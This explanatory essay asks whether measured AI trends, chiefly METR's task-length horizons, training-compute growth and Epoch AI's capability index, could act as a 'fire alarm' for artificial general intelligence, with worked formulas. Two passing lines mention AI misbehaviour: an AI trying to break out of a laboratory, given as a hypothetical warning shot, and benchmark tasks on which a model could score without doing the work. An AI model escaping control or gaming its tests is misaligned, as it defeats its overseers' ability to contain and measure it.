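# Can AI capability trends replace a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence?

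## What would a trend have to do to replace a fire alarm?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers disagree about how near it is. A fire alarm for AGI would be a sign that appears before AGI exists and makes it common knowledge that AGI is near and that acting on this is socially acceptable. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

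*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that no such alarm will come (MIRI, 2017). Researchers have since developed ways to measure AI progress that hardly existed then. These measurements have prompted the reply that the world can do without a single dramatic event, because steady trends already show where AI is heading. Such trends include the length of task that AI agents can complete and the computing power used in training.

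### Permission to act

Yudkowsky began with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire as smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, while a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation was that people are embarrassed to look panicky, so each tries to seem calm while watching the others, who are doing the same.

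Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, notes that Darley and Latané favoured a slightly different account, in which people with relaxed neighbours fail to see the smoke as a possible danger. The difference matters for trends because better measurements would help someone who misreads the smoke, but not someone who reads it correctly and fears looking foolish. That person already has enough information and lacks only assurance about everyone else.

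Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm gets people to leave a building by removing their fear of looking foolish. He pointed out that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, and that he could not remember leaving a building for an alarm and finding a fire. Yet people walk out for the alarm and sit through the smoke. The alarm lets each of them know that the others have heard it too, so nobody loses face by leaving.

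A fire alarm provides evidence of a fire, notice of roughly how long people have to get out, and coordination, since people can act together without embarrassment. Smoke is good evidence of a fire, but it is bad at coordinating people. Yudkowsky thought that signs of AGI would be like smoke, which is "always going to be arguable".

Yudkowsky expected this not only because experts tend to be contrary, but also because people are poor judges of how much intelligence a task requires. Machines' first impressive feats will therefore tend to be the ones whose difficulty people overestimated most. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned a little about AI progress and a good deal about how much easier chess was than it had looked. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, was better evidence because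 its methods were more general. But anyone could still say publicly that Go had turned out to be easy too, and nobody could prove them wrong.

The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars as achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. Machines have since managed them without any wide agreement that AGI was close. The explainer also distinguishes a fire alarm from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A warning shot can frighten people without showing how soon AGI will arrive.

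Yudkowsky argued that anyone proposing an alarm must argue convincingly "how much time it means we have left" and name the projects that people should start only after it sounds. Most candidates fail the first requirement. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, suggested watching for "canaries", early achievements that would warn of AGI as a canary's death warned miners of gas. In a forum discussion of his proposal, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, one participant objected that people should worry much sooner unless there is ample time between the canaries' collapse and AGI.

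No measurement can meet the requirement to name projects that should wait until later. Yudkowsky repeated the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that if astronomers knew aliens would land in thirty years, nobody would wait twenty-five years before thinking about it. Research on making AI safe was already possible in 2017, so there was no reason to postpone it until an alarm. Waiting for an alarm makes sense only when acting early would be very costly or useless. Halting the training of powerful models might qualify, since the cost would be large and would be wasted if AGI were still far off. To tie such an action to a trend, people have to agree beforehand on a threshold, the value of the measurement at which they will act.

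### From "no models" to a measured curve

Another of Yudkowsky's complaints, and the one that trends address best, was that confident talk about AGI, whether near or far, rested on "no models" of progress in the field. At a conference he asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. They named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to.

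He also cited a survey of 352 researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years, but a random subset who were asked instead about every task gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that the researchers had no real estimate to report. Part of the gap may come from the order of the questions, since those asked about occupations had first estimated dates for several individual occupations and may have wanted their answers to be consistent. Even so, neither figure seems to come from a worked-out model.

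Without a model of progress toward AGI, a breakthrough doesn't help people estimate how far away AGI is. Yudkowsky expected that after the next advance nobody would know how many more AGI required, and that this would stay true until very near the end. The situation is similar to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start, and it is still twenty just before the roll that succeeds, because earlier rolls give no information about when a one will come up.

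People who reply with trends think AI progress is less like the die than like a tank filling at a measured rate. Their evidence usually comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare AI models, and usually concerns frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date. METR, a research organisation that tests such models, times skilled people on multi-step tasks and then gives the same tasks to the models. In 2025 it reported that the length of task the models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months, according to the interview *The most important graph in AI right now*. Yudkowsky's panel had nothing comparable to consult. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, grants that METR's trend "has its flaws" but in early 2026 still considered it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding.

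### How a doubling time gives notice

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is how long it takes to double. If a quantity starts at Q₀ and has a doubling time d, its value after a time t is

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/d).

A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, 64-fold in two years and 512-fold in three. If it doubles every seven months, it grows only a little more than threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis of METR's data, estimates that the length of task that models could handle grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently.

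The formula also gives the time until the quantity reaches a target value T, which is d × log₂(T/Q₀). The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. If a model can complete one-hour tasks, its successors will need a little over seven doublings to complete tasks of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. At four months per doubling, that would take about 29 months.

Charts of exponential growth normally use a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps up the axis stand for equal multiplications. On the version of METR's chart in Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, each gridline marks a tenfold increase. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a scale, and its slope gives the doubling time. On an ordinary scale, the early growth is hard to see. With a four-month doubling time, a quantity that grows for three years is still at only an eighth of its final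 value after two. METR's series runs from tasks of two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, a value that METR considers too long for its current tasks to measure reliably. That is about fifteen doublings, most of which would be too small to see on an ordinary scale.

The strongest argument for trends is that a curve with a known doubling time lets people predict when things will happen and check those predictions along the way, while even a dramatic event shows only that something has already happened. If AI can do eight-hour tasks on schedule, people should become more confident in the date predicted for 160-hour tasks, and if that happens late, they can push the date back. They can also start preparing well before the end point. Because a trend covers many tasks and models, it depends little on any one feat, which somewhat weakens the old objection that chess was easy all along.

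Two further arguments support the reply. First, Neil Thompson, Matthias Mertens and their colleagues at MIT examined thousands of tasks across the US economy and found that AI's abilities rise steadily rather than in sudden surges. HyperAI's summary, *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought*, describes advances as "generally visible in advance". Second, people who expected a trend to flatten have been wrong in some famous cases. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalls official forecasters who predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level out, while it continued at the same rate. (A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, which climbs and then flattens.) His examples are cases where the sceptics were wrong, and no physical quantity doubles for ever, but they do shift some of the burden of proof onto anyone who says that a trend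 is about to flatten.

This kind of notice requires knowing the curve's current value, its doubling time, and the value that matters. Small disagreements about the doubling time move the date a long way. With a seven-month doubling time, the 160-hour task in the example above is more than four years off; with a three-month doubling time, it is less than two. METR (2026) warns that different reasonable ways of extending its set of tasks could yield quite different trends. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique, counts only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the frontier moved during 2025. The value that matters is the least certain of the three. Nobody has shown that AGI corresponds to a month-long task, or a year-long one, and METR thinks there is a good argument that an AGI's horizon would be infinite.

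### No moment at which everyone looks up

Even if the numbers are good, coordination is a separate matter, and the definition of common knowledge is important here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) contrasts it with mutual knowledge, which requires only that each person knows the thing. Every student in a class may know that the teacher will be late but think that nobody else does. Once one of them says it aloud to the class, they all know that they all know.

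An announcement can change what people do even if everyone already knows its content. The encyclopedia's example is a picnic at which some diners have sauce on their faces, and each diner can see every face but their own. Suppose only Ann and Ben are messy. Each already knows that somebody is messy, but neither does anything. The cook then announces that at least one diner has sauce on their face, and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. Ann now reasons that if her own face were clean, Ben would have seen no messy face, realised that he was the messy one, and wiped. Since he did not, she must be messy. Ben reasons the same way about her, and at the second ring both wipe their faces. Before the announcement Ann could not have reasoned this way, because for all she knew, her face was clean and Ben did not know that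 anyone was messy.

Experiments suggest that ordinary people use the distinction. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, offered participants a joint venture that paid off only if a partner joined too. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker had broadcast the payoffs than when a messenger had told both partners, or each had learned them separately. Peters and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019. The share who chose to work together was 39% with private knowledge, 43% and 55% in two intermediate conditions, and 70% with common knowledge, though the replication kept only 247 participants after excluding 345.

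De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, asked how people reach common knowledge when no mind can hold an endless chain of "she knows that he knows". They argue that people rely on public events. Such an event must be publicly salient, meaning that people notice that others can notice it. Residents who each watch an act of vandalism through a crack in the curtains have only private knowledge of it. In one study, participants read about two characters who learned of an event. When the characters had seen it together, 63% of participants judged that beliefs about each other's beliefs were justified to any depth, compared with 23% when one had learned of it without the other's knowledge. The stories involved only two people, so the result may not extend to a whole society.

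An exponential curve fits this account badly because it has no special point. The quantity in the earlier example doubles over any four months, and on a logarithmic chart each new point lands on the expected line. Nothing in the data marks one month as the time to act, so somebody has to choose the month on other grounds. The more regular the trend is, the more useful it is for advance notice, but the less each new point surprises people and interrupts what they are doing.

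Publishing a chart of a trend is an event, and an institution can try to use it to make the trend common knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, presents its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a way to "promote a shared understanding among governments, industry, and the public". This can work if enough people read the report and know that the others have read it. But they may still disagree about what the trend means and what would count as a sensible response.

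Yudkowsky imagined a flood of papers in which AI mastered one fundamental ability after another at an increasing pace, until even sober researchers ventured that AGI might be only fifteen years away. He expected people to disagree even in the last years or months. Critics would point to whatever AI could not yet do, and prominent heads of laboratories would call the worry foolish. He also called this scenario implausibly specific and thought there was a real chance of little visible sign at all. He suggested that anyone who feels too uncertain to act first imagine believing that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, then imagine that everyone else believes it too and agrees on the right policy for that case. If acting feels easy only in the second step, something other than uncertainty about the date was stopping them, and a more accurate date will not remove that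 obstacle.

Some people who take the trends seriously still worry about looking foolish if they act on them. A contributor to the forum discussion *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, who was "appropriately terrified" of AGI by about 2030, cautioned against acting as if that date were near certain, partly because "we will look pretty crazy for setting off a false alarm". A number can quickly change one person's behavior. *Warning shots* describes how its writer, who had long known that eating pizza several times a week was unhealthy, changed his habits only when a blood test put his triglycerides well into the high range. He could change his diet on his own, but a company that slows its AI work because of a chart needs to know how its rivals have read the same chart and what they think is a reasonable response.

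## How is the length of task an AI can complete measured?

Such a company and its rivals would most likely be looking at METR's plot of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time skilled people take to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) set out the method for METR. METR revised the set of tasks in January and November 2026, and the time horizon's doubling time changed with each revision.

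### Choosing tasks and timing people

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks that require skills used in software engineering and AI research. The shortest 66 take a person between one and thirty seconds. One of these is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, a kind of small program. Another 97, mostly from the HCAST collection, take from a minute to about thirty hours. One of the shorter ones is to look up a fact on Wikipedia. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data should be converted from one format to another, and write a script that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster. The last seven tasks are machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench set, and each takes an expert about eight hours.

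A program scores every task, so METR can only include work whose result a program can check. The tasks also require little context, meaning knowledge of a project that an experienced employee has picked up but that isn't in the instructions.

METR timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on the HCAST tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average and worked in the same computing environment as the models. METR paid bonuses for success and speed, and recorded their screens to catch cheating. About 460 attempts yielded 286 usable successes. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single slow worker affects less than an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks METR had no usable successful time,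 so its researchers estimated the length.

METR's own employees timed themselves on the tasks lasting seconds. For RE-Bench, METR set the task length at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

### From success rates to a horizon

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands and read the results. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at the human level, so a model gets no partial credit. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes.

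For each model, this produces a list of tasks with a human time and a success rate for each. Success falls as human time rises, and the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in success between tasks. METR summarises the relationship for each model with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

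p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person a time t, and METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets the steepness of the curve. A model with a high β succeeds on nearly all tasks shorter than its horizon and fails on nearly all longer ones, while the success rate of a model with a low β falls gradually over a wide range of lengths.

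The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. METR does not need to estimate difficulty from the answers, because it measures difficulty by how long the tasks take humans.

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t(p) = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and succeeds on 90% of 15-minute tasks. A 90% success rate means odds of nine to one, and 15 minutes is an eighth of two hours, so 8^β = 9 and β is about 1.06. The 80% horizon is then 120 minutes divided by 4^(1/1.06), or about 32 minutes. On the same curve, the model would succeed on about 19% of eight-hour tasks.

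Real models show a similar gap, and sometimes a much wider one. Kwa and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. If the model's success rate had fallen with task length as steeply as in the toy example, its 80% horizon would have been about 78 minutes.

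The flatter curve may partly result from the logistic formula used to fit it. METR (2026) reported that the fit is very sensitive to how well models do on very easy tasks. This sensitivity tends to flatten the curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. For recent models, other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

An outside re-analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, whereas tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. If a model succeeds on 90% of typical half-hour tasks, an unusually easy one can add at most ten percentage points, but an unusually hard one can take away far more, so the average across all half-hour tasks is below 90%. Since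 METR's alternative curves lengthen the 80% horizon and this argument shortens it, the 80% figures deserve less trust than the 50% ones as statements of what a model can do. The re-analysis also found that the correction shifts forecast dates by no more than about a year, because it lowers the whole series together.

### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the date when its developer announced it, and fits a straight line by least squares:

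ln h = a + b × (release date).

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by b. For example, in METR's January 2026 figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has one of 214 minutes. The horizon rose 61-fold, or 5.9 doublings, in 29 months, so each doubling took about 4.9 months. Fitting a line to all the models in the series makes the estimate less sensitive to any one model that does unusually well or badly. For the models since 2023, the line gives a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months.

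In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues studied 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found a doubling time of 212 days, usually quoted as seven months. The 95% confidence interval, the range of plausible values, was 171 to 249 days. They computed it by redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts at random 10,000 times and looking at how much the result varied. The doubling time for 80% horizons was almost the same, at 213 days.

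Kwa and colleagues also checked that the trend did not depend on the seconds-long tasks they had added to measure models as old as GPT-2. Without those tasks, and with only models from 2023 onwards, the doubling time was 191 days, and the line extended backwards matched the older models well. The same method also showed exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. The doubling time there was about 70 days, compared with 104 for METR's own tasks over a similar period. The researchers attribute the difference to annotators underestimating how long the easiest problems take.

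The slope of the line is more reliable than any single point on it. If METR picks tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor. Multiplying every h by the same number c adds ln c to every point on the chart, which moves the line up without changing its slope, b. The same is true if the people whose times were used to measure the tasks were all slow.

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, though some of these times are based on a few attempts or on a researcher's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much this matters using METR's data. Allowing for the uncertainty widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and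 another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people worked on the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks. The horizons of recent models depend on the long tasks, so these models would look weaker than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

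### What a two-hour horizon means

METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a model's horizon by "human expert completion time". METR notes that models are usually much faster than people on tasks they solve, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. The horizon also doesn't show how long a model can safely run without supervision, since the model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon.

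The horizon also depends on whose time METR counts. Kwa and colleagues tested AI agents on a small set of real changes to METR's own software, which took contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents did about as well as their horizons predicted when METR measured task length by the contractors' times, but worse than predicted when it used the maintainers' times. A task that takes a capable newcomer two hours may therefore take someone who knows the project about 7 to 24 minutes. The maintainers' times are more relevant to an employer considering whether AI can replace experienced staff.

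Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed the tasks using a very small and biased sample of its peers, and that the tasks are contrived. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: a program scores everything, no task involves other agents, and few tasks involve limited resources or penalties for mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and people can disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

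Witkin concludes that we learn "almost nothing" from the chart about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. His objections seriously weaken the claim that a model can do two hours of somebody's job, but they weaken the trend less. A biased sample of the people used to time the tasks shifts all the horizons together, unless the bias differs between short and long tasks. Unrealistic tasks would distort the trend only if AI were improving more slowly on realistic ones.

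Kwa and colleagues tested whether AI improves more slowly on messier tasks. They listed 16 features that make real work messier, such as novelty, scarce resources and the need to coordinate in real time, and counted how many each longer task had. Among tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But AI improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, and success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups. The tasks had 3.2 of these features on average, and none had more than eight. Writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen, so the test did not cover the kind of work that matters most for AI research.

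### The series from 2025 to spring 2026

METR added new models to the chart during 2025. By the end of the year it was running short of hard tasks, and in January 2026 it released a revised set, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or a model could get the points without doing the work. The new set has 228 tasks, and the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The additional long tasks narrowed the uncertainty about the best models. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from about 21 hours to about 12. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute, but this accounted for little of the change in the results.

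METR re-measured 14 models. Most of the new horizons were within the old confidence intervals, but the trend became steeper because some early estimates fell and some later ones rose. Two versions of GPT-4 came out 35% and 57% lower, while GPT-5 rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties from the old ones, so that the two task sets measure slightly different things.

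| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Models since 2019 | Models since 2023 | Models since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 170 tasks | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |

METR did not re-measure any model from before 2023, so the 196 days in the lower row rely on the old values for those models. The choice of starting year affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. With the new tasks, the line since 2024 is more than twice as steep as the line since 2019. If progress really did speed up in 2024, the steeper line fits recent models better, but it is based on fewer models over a shorter period, so one or two unusual results can change it more easily.

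In March 2026 METR made a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The same month, METR tested whether its results depended on the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, which might have been in a model's training data. Removing those tasks barely changed the 50% horizon of most models, but it lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. The drop was due to the model's high scores on RE-Bench, and METR thought those scores were legitimate.

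METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks about 12 hours long. Lee points out that this was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The increase could reflect real acceleration or chance.

### The update of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next revision on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, between the two recent figures from Time Horizon 1.1. In the post's full title, they add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

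*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes METR's new tasks, including some that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original set and some that are more open-ended. The series needed hard tasks, but METR more often has to estimate their lengths instead of timing people. Even in January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, because paying skilled people to spend days on each is expensive.

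Errors in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks distort the doubling time more than errors that affect all tasks equally. If METR's researchers overestimate the longest tasks by a factor of two and estimate the rest correctly, the task length measured for the newest models will be one doubling too high. A doubling time of 3.6 months implies about 6.7 doublings over two years. Removing the extra one lengthens the doubling time to about 4.2 months, which is still far shorter than the seven months estimated in 2025.

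METR also gave the models tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, the models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers, who scored the designs, considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have still improved on the evaluation-design test. METR rated the work of newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than usefulness to METR, since a design can be above it and still not be useful to anyone there. Two ratings a year apart also don't give a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects that trends on this kind of work will remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist outside METR, welcomed the more creative tests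 and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

AI could plausibly improve faster on the kind of task that METR's original chart measures because of how companies train models. They partly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to become clear. According to MIT Technology Review, the central question about the new results is whether the gains on checkable tasks carry over to the others.

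OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November 2026 update, reported that AI agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents are improving quickly on real work too, but the task length at which they succeed half the time seems to be only about two or three hours there. METR's figure for the best model in April was about 17 hours.

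If OpenAI measures tasks by how long its own researchers take, that may explain much of the gap, since people who know a project can be 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors. The gap is larger at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% on tasks of only about 16 minutes, one thirty-third of the length he derives from benchmark trends. The exact ratio is uncertain because he derives that length from a general capability score rather than a direct METR measurement, but familiarity with the code is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

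In OpenAI's figures, success also varied with the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, 35% at launching it, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. METR's logistic curve doesn't account for these differences because it predicts success only from how long a task takes humans.

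## Which other trends are offered as warnings?

METR's chart mostly covers software work that a program can check. Other researchers measure what companies put into AI, mainly computing power and money, or use different tests of what the models can do. Inputs usually give longer notice than test scores, because companies have to pay for computing power and build it before they can use it, but test scores measure abilities directly.

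### Computing power and money

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Researchers call the total its training compute and count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). Companies rarely publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the training run achieves. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 100,000 of them running for 100 days at 40% utilisation perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders who know more about the model than about the chips can instead multiply about six by the model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Either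 way, an error in any one factor changes the estimate in proportion.

*Trends in AI* (2026), a page that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November, is a standard source for such estimates. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, and estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys in chips has risen about 1.5-fold a year. Together, these two rates imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, with most of the growth coming from higher spending.

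Training compute can be forecast some way ahead because companies can't train on chips they don't have, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, as assumed earlier, the whole of Colossus 2 could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations and Hyperion about 1.3 × 10²⁸, roughly ten and twenty-five times the compute used to train Grok 4.

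The same arithmetic suggests that fivefold annual growth will become hard to sustain. If the largest training run grew at that rate from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by January 2028, which would occupy all of Hyperion for about seven months. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Developers could compensate for the lost growth by spreading a run over several sites.

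Money and chip production also limit growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If that fourfold growth continued, Anthropic alone would be spending $1 trillion a year by early 2029, an amount the whole AI industry's capital spending is only now approaching.

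The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Leading companies can increase their own computing power faster than this by taking a larger share of the chips, but Epoch AI notes that once they hold most of them, their growth will depend on total production. In a report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI nevertheless judged the obstacles to continuing current trends until 2030 "likely to be surmountable".

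### Less compute, better model

Even if forecasts of compute are right, they don't settle what the resulting models will be able to do, as OpenAI's 2025 releases show. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times more compute than its predecessor. Continuing the pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released five months earlier. OpenAI had shifted its focus to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text.

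GPT-5 was nonetheless much better than GPT-4.5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, GPT-4.5 has 138 points and GPT-5 has 150. Someone who judged progress by the size of the largest training runs would have expected GPT-5 to score lower.

The figure for a final training run also leaves out the experiments that come before it. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run used less. Total research spending is therefore a better guide than the size of one run, which is a problem for any law that applies above a fixed amount of training compute.

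More compute has reliably produced better models, so the growth in compute is good evidence that AI will keep improving. But we still can't tell from spending which abilities will come, or when. Compute has grown at about the same rate since 2020, yet the ECI began to rise more than twice as fast in 2024, and nobody could have foreseen that change from the compute trend.

### How Epoch AI combines many benchmarks

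The ECI uses the same item response theory as METR's time horizons. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)).

Here σ is the S-shaped function from METR's method, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Unlike METR, Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' scores. If models that do well elsewhere fail a benchmark, the fit gives it a high difficulty. Epoch AI can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they took different tests, as long as there is enough overlap in testing to connect them.

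Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. In principle, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, Epoch AI observed that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. The best score now rises by about 14 points a year, which by that conversion means the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to METR's recent estimates.

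Epoch AI first described the acceleration as a change from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. It now gives separate rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this was a real change by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results, mainly those from the following six months. A pair of straight lines, with the steeper one for reasoning models, predicted best on the ECI, METR's horizons and a mathematics index. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

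WeirdML, a programming benchmark, showed no acceleration. Models taking it get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, but companies have been training them under different conditions. The three measures that accelerated focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so the ECI may have sped up more than AI's abilities in general.

Better scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a job. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard it expects of an employee. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that benchmark scores may not reflect how far AI has automated AI research in practice.

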